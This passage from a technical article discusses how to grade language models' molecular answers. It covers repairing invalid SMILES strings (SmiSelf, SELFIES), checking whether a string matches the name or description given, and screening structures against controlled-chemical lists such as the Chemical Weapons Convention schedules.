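Tao and colleagues tested whether language models could do the same job without special training. They used ChEBI-20, a set of 33,010 molecules with short descriptions, and kept about 3,300 for testing. GPT-3.5 and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 each received ten worked examples and wrote a SMILES string for each test description. GPT-3.5 wrote invalid strings 11.3% of the time and GPT-4 did so 10.1% of the time. About half of the invalid strings had a parenthesis error.

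A model then received the invalid string and the description, and wrote a new string. RDKit checked it, and the cycle repeated until the string was valid or the attempts ran out. In some runs GPT-3.5 corrected its own strings, and in others it or another model corrected GPT-4's. Because the corrector could read the description, it could ignore the broken string and answer the question itself. A grader that used this method could therefore credit the model under test for the corrector's answer.

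Repairs also depend on the instructions given to the corrector. *Empowering LLMs for Structure-Based Drug Design via Exploration-Augmented Latent Inference* (2026) includes a repair prompt that tells the model never to return an empty string. Even the two characters `/.` should become `C` (methane). The prompt also gives `C(C)(C)(C)(C)` as an example of an atom with too many bonds, which the model should shorten to `C(C)(C)C`. But the first string is valid neopentane, with exactly four bonds at the central carbon, and the change turns it into isobutane. A drug-design program may need some molecule to continue, but a corrector used for grading must be able to report that it found no repair.

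A model can also "repair" a string that isn't broken. *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to translate a molecule into SMILES from SELFIES, a notation in which any sequence of symbols describes a possible molecule. The model treated the SELFIES symbols as damaged SMILES and tried to correct them, which produced a valid but incorrect SMILES string.

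### Repairing a string by rule

*Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)* (2019) introduced SELFIES, a molecular string format designed to eliminate invalid strings. Ethanol is written `[C][C][O]`, and a symbol such as `[=C]` adds a carbon with a double bond if valence allows.

In *Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedding Strings (SELFIES) library*, Lo, Pollice and colleagues (2023) explain how the SELFIES decoder works. The decoder tracks how many more bonds the latest atom can form, starting from a valence limit for each type of atom. If the next symbol specifies too many, the decoder lowers the bond order. For example, the SMILES string `CO=C` is invalid because its oxygen has three bonds. In the SELFIES version, `[C][O][=C]`, the oxygen can form only one more bond when the decoder reaches the last symbol. The decoder therefore makes a single bond, which gives `COC`, dimethyl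 ether. If an atom can form no more bonds, the decoder ignores the rest of the chain.

GPT-4 did worse when it had to write SELFIES directly, as GPT-5-mini did in Runcie and colleagues' test. Tao and colleagues deleted any symbols that don't exist in the notation, so all of GPT-4's answers were valid, but its exact-match rate was 17.9%, against 28.0% with SMILES. They suggest this is because models have seen far less SELFIES than SMILES in training.

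SmiSelf lets the model write SMILES and uses SELFIES only to repair invalid strings. The paper that introduces it demonstrates the repair on a broken string for aspirin, `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1=C(=O)O)`, which has an extra `=` after the ring and an extra parenthesis at the end.

1. **Lenient parsing.** The SELFIES library normally refuses to convert invalid SMILES, so SmiSelf has its own parser. This skips the unmatched parenthesis and builds a molecular graph, although two carbons (one in the ring and the one next to it) have five bonds each.
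2. **Conversion to SELFIES.** SmiSelf writes the graph as SELFIES symbols. The carbon after the ring becomes `[=C]`.
3. **Decoding.** When the decoder reaches `[=C]`, the ring carbon has only one bond left, so the double bond becomes a single one. The new carbon then has three bonds left, enough for the double bond to one oxygen and the single bond to the other.
4. **Conversion to SMILES.** The result is `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, which is aspirin.

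The repair succeeds here because the faulty bond comes after the correct ones. The decoder always keeps earlier bonds and lowers the order of later ones, so the result can depend on which atom the string starts from. For example, three carbons joined by a triple bond and a double bond give the middle carbon five bonds. Written as `[C][#C][=C]`, this graph decodes to `C#CC` (propyne), but written from the other end, as `[C][=C][#C]`, it decodes to `C=C=C` (allene). Both molecules have the formula C3H4, and the faulty graph gives no reason to prefer either.

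SELFIES decoding rules can even add atoms. `CC(C)(C)(C)C` is neopentane with one methyl group too many. In SELFIES, a branch is a branch symbol, a length symbol, and the branch's atoms. After two branches, the central carbon has one bond left, which the decoder reserves for the main chain, so it skips the third branch symbol and reads the length symbol, here `[C]`, as another carbon. Under Lo and colleagues' rules, the result is `CC(C)(C)CCC` (2,2-dimethylpentane), which has seven carbons, compared with six in the invalid string and five in neopentane.

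### Few repaired strings were correct

The table compares SmiSelf with the language models. The last column gives an estimate of how similar the repaired strings are to the right molecule, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the benchmarks above.

| Writer | Repairer | Invalid strings made valid | Exact match before → after | Similarity of repaired strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 71% | 13.9% → 14.1% | 0.33 |
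| GPT-3.5 | SmiSelf | 100% | 13.9% → 14.1% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 81% | 28.0% → 28.0% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 28.0% → 28.0% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | SmiSelf | 100% | 28.0% → 28.2% | 0.53 |

Tao and colleagues average the similarity over valid strings only, so the average for the repaired strings can be worked out from the figures before and after. For GPT-4 with SmiSelf, the average fell from 0.739 (over the 89.9% of strings that were valid) to 0.718 (over all of them), which gives

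(0.718 − 0.899 × 0.739) ÷ 0.101 ≈ 0.53.

The overall average fell because it now included the repaired strings, not because SmiSelf had damaged the valid ones. The estimates may be off by a few hundredths because the published figures are rounded. The estimates for the language models also cover only the strings they managed to repair.

SmiSelf repaired about 333 of GPT-4's invalid strings, and about seven of them (2%) became the right molecule. Of the GPT-4 strings that were already valid, 31% were the right molecule. Similarly, the separately trained correction stage of TGM-DLM, a text-to-molecule model, raised its validity rate from 78.9% to 87.1% but left its exact-match rate at 24.2%.

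Repair was more useful when many answers were acceptable. Tao and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 for 100 acrylates, a family of compounds used to make plastics. With an ordinary prompt, 23% of the strings were valid and 19% were acrylates. After repair with SmiSelf, all were valid and 83% were acrylates. Most of the invalid strings evidently contained a correctly written acrylate group. An invalid string can therefore contain enough information to identify the intended family of molecules, even if it doesn't identify the exact molecule.

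### Do invalid strings come from poor answers?

Michael Skinnider argued in *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models* (2024) that specialist models do better when they can write invalid strings. These models learn from a collection of molecules and generate new, similar ones. They assign a probability to each string they write, and Skinnider found that the invalid strings tended to have low probabilities. Discarding them therefore removes many of a model's worst outputs. *Ludwig Link*, published by Ludwig Cancer Research, where Skinnider works, adds that forcing a model to produce valid output hampers its learning and limits the range of molecules it explores.

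SMILES and SELFIES differ in many ways, so comparing them could not show that the filtering itself was responsible. Skinnider therefore removed the valency constraints from SELFIES, which allowed it to describe impossible molecules, such as one with five bonds to a carbon atom. He then discarded the impossible molecules that the models generated. The rest resembled the training molecules more closely than molecules from models using ordinary SELFIES did. This supports his explanation, because the notation was otherwise the same.

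The result carries over to general language models only in part. Someone who needs a million new molecules can discard the failures and generate more, but a grader usually has only one answer, and discarding it doesn't improve it. An invalid string could still be a sign of model uncertainty. Tao and colleagues' results fit this, since GPT-4's repaired strings had an average similarity of 0.53 and its valid ones 0.74. But the invalid strings may have come from larger molecules, or the repair may have made them worse. Runcie and colleagues found that GPT-5 could often list the atoms and bonds of a molecule whose SMILES it got wrong, which is another reason for caution.

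### Repair policies for graders

A repaired string is partly the repairer's work, so a good guess by the repairer gives the model credit for a molecule it did not write. But if the grader refuses all repairs, the tetralin answer counts as a complete failure because of one character that a chemist would overlook. Refusing all repairs is a problem in a safety test because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

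A better prompt can prevent some failures that would otherwise need repair. In *VALID-Mol*, Malikussaid and Nuha (2025) asked a language model to modify molecules and found that a program could use only 3% of its answers. The model had mixed the SMILES with explanations. After three revisions of the prompt, which specified the answer format and added other instructions, 83% of the answers were usable. Asking for the SMILES in a marked field is therefore worth doing before trying repair.

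For the remaining failures, a grader has three main options.

Scoring the string as written is the easiest policy to reproduce, and it measures what a user would get by pasting the string into the same software. It also counts every small mistake as a failure.

The grader should allow a list of typographical fixes, written before seeing any answers, and each fix should depend only on the string. Skipping an unmatched closing parenthesis meets this condition. Closing an open ring does not, because `C1CCCCC` could be a slip for cyclohexane (`C1CCCCC1`), methylcyclopentane (`C1CCCC1C`) or, if the digit is the mistake, hexane (`CCCCCC`). Adding a missing hydrogen to an aromatic nitrogen is safe in pyrrole but not in 4-methylimidazole, where either nitrogen could carry it.

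Even removing spaces can change which molecule a string represents. Malikussaid and Nuha's program removes whitespace before it checks a string. With default settings, RDKit reads `CC O` as ethane with the name "O", but it reads `CCO` as ethanol. Trimming only the spaces at the ends avoids this.

The grader scores each original string, applies the listed fixes to any that fail, scores those again, and records both scores. *TSSR* (2026) sets a precedent by training a molecule generator with different rewards for valid, repaired and unrepairable strings. A repaired string loses half a point, and one that stays invalid scores −1. A single blended score like this suits training, but two separate scores are more informative for grading.

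The table applies these policies, along with free repair by a language model, to three strings:

| Policy | The tetralin string | `C1CCCCC` for cyclohexane | `/.` |
|---|---|---|---|
| as written | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| listed fixes | correct | invalid | invalid |
| free repair | depends on the repairer | depends on the repairer | possibly methane |
| both scores | invalid, then correct | invalid both times | invalid both times |

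Recording the scores from both before and after the fixes seems best, because it keeps the strict result and shows how much the fixes added. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90 valid strings, 70 of them correct, and the listed fixes make another six valid, four of them correct. The exact-match rate is then 70% as written and 74% after the fixes. Anyone who objects to a particular fix can ignore the second figure, and a specialist can look at the four strings that are still invalid.

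The grader also has to state how those four count in any average. *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations* compares models using SMILES with models using DeepSMILES, a variant with simpler rules for rings and branches. For valid strings alone, the average similarity was almost the same, 0.67 for SMILES and 0.66 for DeepSMILES. But only 43.5% of the SMILES strings were valid, against 54.2% for DeepSMILES. Counting each invalid string as zero gives averages of about 0.29 for SMILES and 0.36 for DeepSMILES, so DeepSMILES scores clearly higher.

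None of this applies if a model uses RDKit to correct its string before it answers. The model made the correction itself, so the grader can score the final string as written.

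## Consistency tests: does the string match the molecule the text names?

An answer that contains a SMILES string usually also names or describes the molecule in words, and the two can disagree. Cai and colleagues' published example uses 5-methoxy-2-methyl-1,3-benzothiazol-4-ol, and one correct string for it is `COc1ccc2sc(C)nc2c1O`. A model might give the right name but write `Oc1ccc2sc(C)nc2c1OC`. Moving that single `C` from the front of the string to the end swaps the positions of the methoxy and hydroxyl groups.

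| Property | Molecule in the text | Molecule in the string |
|---|---|---|
| Position 4 | hydroxyl | methoxy |
| Position 5 | methoxy | hydroxyl |
| Formula | C9H9NO2S | C9H9NO2S |
| Molar mass | 195.24 g/mol | 195.24 g/mol |
| Non-hydrogen atoms | 13 | 13 |
| Rings | 2 | 2 |
| Groups on the rings | one hydroxyl, one methoxy, one methyl | one hydroxyl, one methoxy, one methyl |
| Systematic name | 5-methoxy-2-methyl-1,3-benzothiazol-4-ol | 4-methoxy-2-methyl-1,3-benzothiazol-5-ol |

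These are different compounds, but a grader who checks only the formula, mass, rings and list of groups will find no error. Comparing the two structures by canonical SMILES or InChIKey reveals the difference, but the text must first be converted to a structure.

### Formulas and atom counts

If an answer states a formula or a molar mass, a program can calculate the same property from the string and compare the two. This catches a missing atom, such as cyclopentane (`C1CCCC1`) written for cyclohexane. It never catches an isomer written for the intended molecule, because isomers have the same formula by definition.

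If the text only describes the molecule, somebody has to count the atoms in the description. Cai and colleagues gave this job to a language model when they built MolLangData. GPT-5.2 wrote each description and reported how many non-hydrogen atoms it implied, and a program discarded the description if that number was wrong. To see how well this filter worked, Cai and colleagues validated 2,000 descriptions, including the ones the filter would have discarded:

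| | Description correct | Description wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Atom count matches | 1,925 | 28 |
| Atom count differs | 13 | 34 |

The filter caught 34 of the 62 wrong descriptions. It also flagged 13 correct ones, presumably because GPT-5.2 had miscounted, so more than a quarter of its 47 flags were false. The count was also not fully independent, because GPT-5.2 had the SMILES in the same prompt, with an instruction not to use it for counting.

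Cai and colleagues examined the wrong descriptions that passed the filter in their main validation set. Each mentioned every ring system and group, but attached a group in the wrong place or described a ring fusion imprecisely. The swapped groups in the benzothiazole are an error of this kind, and counting atoms cannot detect the swap.

### Rings and functional groups

The text may also claim that the molecule contains particular rings or groups. Cook and Masala (2026), in *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, a paper for the ICCS computational science conference, built a program that tests such claims against the string. It works in four steps:

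1. RDKit parses the SMILES string.
2. The program searches the text for chemical claims, such as "contains a hydroxyl group".
3. RDKit calculates what the molecule actually contains. It looks for 21 functional groups by matching patterns of atoms and bonds, measures the rings, and computes properties such as molecular weight.
4. The program labels each claim as verified or hallucinated, and lists features that the text omitted.

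Cook and Masala had three models describe 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds from DrugBank, a drug database. They also scored the grammar of each description from 0 to 1, but a high score did not mean the chemistry was right. For acetic acid, LLaMA mistook the molecule for formaldehyde and scored 1.00, while TxGemma identified it correctly and scored 0.81. MolT5 called it a ketone and a methyl ester and scored 0.78.

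RDKit can show that "ketone" is wrong for `CC(=O)O` because the carbon double-bonded to oxygen is attached to only one other carbon, and a ketone needs two. "Formaldehyde" is harder to check this way because it names a whole molecule and doesn't explicitly name a group. The program would need a structure for formaldehyde to compare with the string.

The same program can test numbers. Cook and Masala collected the models' values for log P, which measures how strongly a compound prefers an oily solvent to water. 94% of TxGemma's descriptions included a value, but these differed from RDKit's by 2.56 on average. The scale is logarithmic, so that is a factor of about 370. RDKit's values are also estimates, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

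Step 2 is the weak point because, as Cook and Masala acknowledge, a wrongly extracted claim leads to a wrong label. To allow for variations in wording, their program accepts words that differ from a group's name by up to three letters. That is loose for chemistry, where "amine" and "amide" differ by one letter and mean different groups. They call the system a proof of concept and do not report how often its labels agree with a chemist's.

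*MolErr2Fix* gives an idea of how many errors such a program could find. Chemists marked 1,193 errors in descriptions that five models had written for 525 molecules. About 27% were wrong functional groups and 13% were wrong counts or chain lengths, which RDKit can often check. Another 7.5% were groups at the wrong position and 9% were wrong stereochemistry, and checking those takes more than a list of groups. Most of the rest concerned the compound's class or the substance it derives from.

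In both studies, the models were given a correct string and wrote faulty text about it, whereas in the benchmarks above, models wrote faulty strings from correct text. A mismatch therefore doesn't show whether the string or the text is wrong.

### Locating the groups

A program can check where groups are as well as count them. The shortest path from the hydroxyl oxygen to the nitrogen is three bonds long in the benzothiazole named in the text, but four in the molecule from the string. If the text places the hydroxyl "on the carbon next to the ring junction on the nitrogen side", the program can use RDKit to test that claim and reject the string.

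*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around the same distinction. Some questions ask how many times a feature occurs in a molecule, and others ask which atoms it involves. For example, propan-1-ol and propan-2-ol each have one hydroxyl group, so a model must locate the group to tell them apart. A third type of question asks for a molecule that meets given conditions. An RDKit program computes or verifies every answer from the molecular graph, without a human or language model as judge.

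Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 open-weight models on the benchmark's 5,111 questions. The best, GPT-OSS 120B at high reasoning effort, answered 46.8% of the counting questions and 42.5% of the locating questions correctly. A question could ask for up to five features and counted as correct only if all were right, which lowers these figures. The leading models usually gave answers in the proper form, often 80% to 90% of the time, so most of their failures were well-formed but wrong. Newer models would probably score higher, but RDKit answers these questions exactly, so a grader has no reason to ask a language model.

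### Building a structure from the name

Each of these checks tests only part of a description. A full comparison needs a second structure that doesn't come from the model's string, and the easiest source is a systematic name. The free program OPSIN (Open Parser for Systematic IUPAC Nomenclature), hosted by the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), converts such names into SMILES and InChI.

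OPSIN splits a name into meaningful pieces, assigns each a role, and assembles the molecule. In "propan-2-ol", `prop` means three carbons, `an` means single bonds, and `2-` and `ol` put a hydroxyl group on the second carbon. In the benzothiazole's name, "1,3-benzothiazol" gives the two fused rings and the numbering of their atoms. The rest of the name puts a hydroxyl on atom 4, a methoxy group on atom 5 and a methyl on atom 2. The grader then compares the canonical SMILES of OPSIN's structure with that of the model's string and finds they differ.

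OPSIN works out a structure by parsing the name, so it can handle a compound that no database contains. ToolUniverse, a library of scientific tools for AI systems, contrasts this with services that look names up in a list. OPSIN also reports an explicit failure when it can't parse a name, so a grading program can distinguish a failed parse from a structure that doesn't match.

Comparing structures also avoids penalizing a model for its choice of name. Toluene, methylbenzene and phenylmethane are all names for the same compound. In ChemIQ, Runcie and colleagues therefore accepted any name that OPSIN converted to the intended molecule.

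MolLangData gives a rough error rate for this check. Cai and colleagues compared names and SMILES strings for about 169,400 single-molecule entries in PubChem. OPSIN gave an error or a warning for 1,206 (0.7%), and its structure did not match the SMILES for another 765 (0.45%). Most of the 765 mismatches came from inconsistent records, such as one in which the SMILES specified the geometry of two double bonds and the name specified only one. PubChem uses software to generate its names, so a language model's names will cause more failures. Even so, 0.45% is far below the rate at which most models write wrong strings, so if OPSIN's structure doesn't match a model's string, the name and the string probably do describe different molecules.

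Some systematic names fit more than one structure. *Unique identifiers for small molecules enable rigorous labeling of their atoms* gives the example of cyclohexane-1,2,3,4,5,6-hexol, which omits stereochemistry and so fits both myo-inositol and scyllo-inositol. If a model writes this name next to the full SMILES of myo-inositol, the structure generated from the name will differ from the one in the SMILES, even though the answer contains no error. The first blocks of their InChIKeys will match, and the grader should accept the pair at that level.

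Trade names and common names have to be looked up in a database, and the result depends on which one is used. *Navigating in vitro bioactivity data by investigating available resources using model compounds* found 157 synonyms for the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in PubChem but only two in ChEBI. Searching ChEBI for "Gaudil", one of the PubChem synonyms, returned nothing, so an unresolved name is not evidence of an error. The databases also gave three different InChIKeys for rosiglitazone, so whether a string matches the name could depend on the database the grader uses.

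### Rebuilding a structure from a description

No parser like OPSIN exists for descriptions in ordinary language, so a person or a model has to read the description and work out the molecule. Cai and colleagues' validation of MolLangData shows how reliable that is. They took 2,000 descriptions that had passed the atom count and gave GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only the text. Each model had up to three attempts to write the molecule's SMILES. The researchers counted a description as correct if all three models rebuilt the original molecule exactly.

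That settled 1,256 of the 2,000. The other 744 went to chemists, who also saw only the text and drew the molecule in chemical drawing software. A program then compared their drawing with the original. Each chemist had three attempts and had to confirm that the text was unambiguous. A description counted as wrong only if two chemists failed. The first chemist approved 709 and the second approved seven more, which brought the total to 1,972 correct descriptions.

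These numbers make it possible to work out how often each model failed on a correct description. GPT-5.2 rebuilt 1,713 molecules, so it wrongly rejected

1,972 − 1,713 = 259 descriptions, or 13.1%.

The table gives the same calculation for all three models. Easy molecules have no fused rings, though they may have rings that share a single atom. Medium ones have one pair of fused rings, and hard ones have more complex ring systems.

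| Model | Molecules rebuilt | Correct descriptions rejected | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,713 | 259 (13.1%) | 9.2% | 15.7% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,705 | 267 (13.5%) | 9.5% | 15.7% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1,427 | 545 (27.6%) | 19.2% | 36.6% | 63.9% |

GPT-5.2 rejected 287 descriptions, of which 259 (90%) were correct. The shares for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 were 91% and 95%. Agreement among the models helped only somewhat. All three failed on 118 descriptions, and the chemists found that 90 of those (76%) were correct.

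A match was far more reliable than a mismatch. The chemists confirmed all 626 descriptions from which only one or two of the models had rebuilt the right molecule, and all 200 in a random sample of those from which all three had. This makes sense because one error anywhere in a molecule of 26 atoms produces a mismatch, while a wrong description will hardly ever lead to exactly the right molecule by chance.

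The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common errors are. Only 1.4% of these descriptions were wrong, so most alarms were bound to be false. If the text and string instead disagreed in 20 of 100 answers, a checker as good as GPT-5.2 would flag those 20 and about 10 of the 80 consistent answers (13.1% of 80). About a third of its alarms would be false.

More attempts and better models both reduce how often a checker rejects correct descriptions. In Cai and colleagues' benchmark of 1,972 correct descriptions, GPT-5.2 rebuilt 68.6% of the molecules in one attempt at medium reasoning effort. As a checker, it would have rejected 31% of the descriptions, compared with 13% after three attempts. GPT-5.5 would have rejected only 7% after one attempt.

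Human experts made fewer mistakes but were slow. The first chemist missed seven (about 1%) of the 716 correct descriptions that reached the experts. Each description took nearly 12 minutes, and all 744 took about 160 hours. A grader can save most of that time by accepting any description that at least one model rebuilds and sending only the rest to an expert. This would have reduced the experts' work on MolLangData from 744 descriptions to 118. Cai and colleagues chose the stricter rule as a safeguard.

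The checker must rebuild the molecule without seeing the string, or it may copy the string. Rebuilding also works only when the description is complete. Given "a benzothiazole with a hydroxyl and a methoxy group", a grader can test whether the string contains those groups but can't determine a unique structure from the text.

### Asking a language model whether they match

Asking a language model whether a name and a string match is simpler, but it was unreliable when Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, tested five models on approved drugs. When the wrong name belonged to a similar molecule, the models rejected it in only 17.5% to 43.1% of cases. The model with the highest rejection rate also rejected 34.5% of the correct names, so it barely distinguished wrong names from correct ones. Wrong names that belonged to much larger or smaller molecules were easier to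 reject, but the rejection rate still ranged from 28.5% to 84.3%.

Another of their experiments suggests why the models miss these conflicts. They gave six models the SMILES string of one drug with the name of another, then asked separate questions about "the molecule". When asked what it was, the models identified it as the named drug 60% to 87% of the time and as the drug in the string at most 1% of the time. When asked whether it contained a benzene ring, they answered correctly for the string almost as often as when they had the string alone. The models seem to use whichever identifier suits the question, without detecting the conflict.

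All of these models are open ones with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and larger recent models may do much better. But the pattern matters when a name and a SMILES string conflict and someone uses the rest of the answer to decide which is right. Suppose a model writes "ethanol (`COC`), boiling point 78 °C". The string `COC` is dimethyl ether, which boils at −24 °C, so the boiling point fits the name. The model may have recalled that boiling point from the name, though, in which case it isn't further evidence that the name is right.

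How a string is written can also affect a model's judgment. Bartmann and colleagues rewrote the same molecules by starting from a different atom, replacing lower-case aromatic rings with alternating double bonds, or changing the ring digits. Each change made all ten leading models less accurate. Some models treated lower-case letters as proof of aromaticity, or read the handedness of an atom directly from `@` and `@@`.

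*Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations* (Yan, Chen and Cho, 2025) measured a related problem by asking models to predict the products of 300 reactions, once with the starting materials written as SMILES and once as systematic names. The two predictions matched at most 1% more often than random guesses would. The models tested, which ranged from GPT-4 to o3-mini, are now old.

Yan and colleagues then trained smaller models to give the same prediction for both notations. The predictions matched more often, but accuracy hardly changed, and the models more often gave the same wrong answer for both. A single answer can also be consistent and wrong, so a grader still needs a reference answer. For example, if the correct answer is propan-2-ol and a model writes "propan-1-ol (`CCCO`)", the name and the string agree, but both are wrong.

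### A decision table for graders

The table combines these checks. A name is resolvable if a parser or database can turn it into a structure. Before recording a disagreement, the grader should compare the two structures in the stages described earlier to see whether they differ only in a salt, a tautomer or a stereochemical mark.

| String valid? | Name resolvable? | Do they agree? | Example | What to do |
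|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | "propan-2-ol", `CC(C)O` | treat them as one molecule and compare it with the reference |
| yes | yes | in connections only | "L-alanine", `NC(C)C(=O)O` | record which one leaves out the stereochemistry, or whether they contradict each other |
| yes | yes | no | "ethanol", `COC` | compare each with the reference and record the conflict |
| yes | no | unknown | "Gaudil" with the SMILES of rosiglitazone | try a second database, then check any claims about formula and groups |
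| no | yes | unknown | "pyrrole", `c1cccn1` | score the name, and score the string as invalid, with any listed fixes recorded separately |
| no | no | unknown | "the usual solvent", `C1CC` | ask a specialist, or record that the answer identifies no molecule |

If the text describes the molecule but doesn't name it, the same table applies, with "rebuilt by at least one checker" in place of "resolvable". The grader should treat a mismatch here more cautiously than one from OPSIN, allowing further attempts and a second model, and asking a chemist before recording a conflict.

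"Unknown" should remain a separate result. If a program counts every unresolved name as a disagreement, an answer that uses a trade name will look worse than one that uses a systematic name for the same drug. If it counts them all as agreements, a model can avoid the check by using obscure names.

### Scoring the name, the string or both

If the name and string conflict and one of them is correct, the grader has to decide how to score the answer. One option is to score the name, because most readers will look up or order a compound by name and ignore the string. Models also tend to be better at names. In *ChemInsight*, they converted common names to systematic names correctly in 44.5% to 78.8% of cases, but to SMILES in only 29.4% to 56.6%. A wrong string beside a correct name may therefore be only a notation error.

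The name in an answer may provide no evidence that the model can produce the right structure if the question already included that name. A model asked for the structure of caffeine can repeat the word "caffeine" and still get every bond wrong, so only the string tests whether it can produce the structure. The string also matters more if software will use the answer. A program that calculates properties or plans a synthesis from SMILES will work on dimethyl ether if the string is `COC`, even if the text names a different molecule.

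The choice can change a model's score considerably. Suppose that in 100 answers, the name and string are both right in 60, only the name in 15, only the string in 5, and neither in 20.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| both must be right | 60% |
| score the string | 65% |
| score the name | 75% |
| either may be right | 80% |

Treating the name and the string as separate claims preserves all this information. The grader records whether each is right and whether they agree, and anyone can calculate the other scores later. If a test needs a single score, its designer should score the name for answers that people will read and the string for answers that go straight into software. The "either" rule is the most generous and the hardest to defend, because it gives a model two guesses and a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which to trust.

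## Compliance tools: comparing structures with lists of controlled chemicals

After identifying the molecule in an answer, a grader must check whether it is on a control list. Customs officers and chemical companies had to make the same check long before language models could write SMILES. Many compared names and registry numbers by hand, and chemists have since developed software that compares structures instead.

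### Individual chemicals and families

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 countries had joined by 2020, bans chemical weapons and lists chemicals in three schedules to support declarations and inspections. The chemicals in Schedule 1 have almost no use except as weapons or as precursors (starting materials) for them. Those in Schedules 2 and 3 also have legitimate uses, which are larger in scale for Schedule 3.

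The Australia Group, an informal forum of 42 countries and the European Union, coordinates export controls. Its precursor list has 89 entries (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023, *Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list*), each naming one chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules also contain family entries, which cover every compound that fits a structural description. Two other lists show the same split between single chemicals and families, those of the World Customs Organization and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement on arms and dual-use goods.

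| List | Main use | Individual chemicals | Family entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | declarations and inspections | yes | yes |
| Australia Group precursor list | export licensing | yes | no |
| Wassenaar Munitions List 7 | export controls on military goods | yes | yes |
| World Customs Organization guide | customs checks | yes | no |

The Australia Group lists chemicals by individual name because export control officers, unlike treaty inspectors, usually don't know enough chemistry to interpret an entry for a whole family.

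The lists also overlap only partly. *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2020) reports that the Convention's schedules covered 40 of the 65 entries then on the Australia Group's list. A grader therefore needs to specify a list when asking whether a chemical is controlled.

A family entry describes a fixed core, called the scaffold, and the groups that may be attached to it. Chemists call this a Markush structure. *Compliance Checker* (2022), a white paper from the chemical software company Chemaxon, traces the idea to Eugene Markush, who used such a structure to claim a group of dyes in a 1924 patent application.

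A list entry can define a family of compounds by structure, as in this invented example for some harmless esters: "dialkyl succinates, where each alkyl group is methyl, ethyl, n-propyl or isopropyl". The scaffold is succinic acid without the hydrogens of its two acid groups, and each end carries one of the four alkyl groups. One member is dimethyl succinate, `COC(=O)CCC(=O)OC`. Four members have the same group at both ends and six have different groups, so the entry covers ten compounds without giving the name or registry number of any of them.

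Real families can be far larger. The first entry in Schedule 1 covers more than two million chemicals, most of which nobody has ever made. Counting variants also makes small families larger. Costanzi and colleagues describe a Schedule 2 entry with ten basic molecules, like the succinate example, and 84 known members when salts, isotope-labelled forms and other variants are included.

### Why names and registry numbers were unreliable

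A control list gives one name per entry, but a shipping document may use another. The Global Partnership's *Using Emerging Technologies to Reduce Proliferation Risks* notes that some chemicals have hundreds of synonyms. An officer who searches the list for a synonym it doesn't include won't find the chemical.

Registry numbers were supposed to solve this problem. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, gives each substance its own number and now has more than 290 million substances in its registry. The number for ethanol is 64-17-5. The last digit is a check on the others, calculated by multiplying them, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and so on, adding the results, and taking the last digit of the sum.

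7 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 45

The sum ends in 5, matching the check digit, so the number is well formed. This test catches most typing errors, but the number for dimethyl ether, 115-10-6, also passes. If a language model gives that number for ethanol, the number is valid but identifies the wrong compound, as a valid SMILES string can.

A more serious problem for list checks is that CAS gives different numbers to different forms of a compound:

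| Compound | Number | Variant | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| acetic acid | 64-19-7 | sodium acetate (salt) | 127-09-3 |
| L-alanine | 56-41-7 | D-alanine (stereoisomer) | 338-69-2 |
| water | 7732-18-5 | heavy water (isotopes) | 7789-20-0 |

You cannot tell from the numbers that the two compounds in each row are related. A list that gives only the number for acetic acid will not match a document that gives the number for sodium acetate, even if the authorities intended to cover both.

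The method doesn't work at all for family entries because they don't give numbers for their members. Argonne National Laboratory's *Cross Reference for Export-Controlled Chemicals* (2020), a booklet for looking up chemicals on several lists, includes substances that the lists name individually but generally leaves out categories.

*The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023), a project summary from the Stimson Center, a US policy institute, describes practical difficulties that customs work adds, including several overlapping lists, export declarations that mix chemical names with other information, and pressure not to delay legitimate shipments. A grader has some of the same problems, since a model's answer may also use a trade name or mention a compound in the middle of a paragraph.

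### Converting first, then comparing

In 2020, Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt proposed instead turning whatever the document contains into a structure and comparing structures. Stefano Costanzi's group at American University then built a prototype, the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT), with the Stimson Center and Canadian government funding. It runs in Instant JChem, a commercial program for databases of chemical structures.

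The method has four steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a list contained acetic acid and the dialkyl succinate family.

1. **Conversion.** The user enters a name, a registry number or a structural identifier such as SMILES, and the program builds the structure. "Sodium acetate" becomes `CC(=O)[O-].[Na+]`.
2. **Standardization.** The program removes the sodium and neutralizes the charge, which gives `CC(=O)O`.
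3. **Comparison with individual entries.** This structure matches the entry for acetic acid, although the user never typed that name.
4. **Comparison with families.** If the user enters "diethyl succinate" instead, no individual entry matches. The program finds the succinate scaffold with an ethyl group at each end, and ethyl is one of the permitted groups, so the family entry matches.

The program then shows the number of matching entries in each list. A search takes a few seconds.

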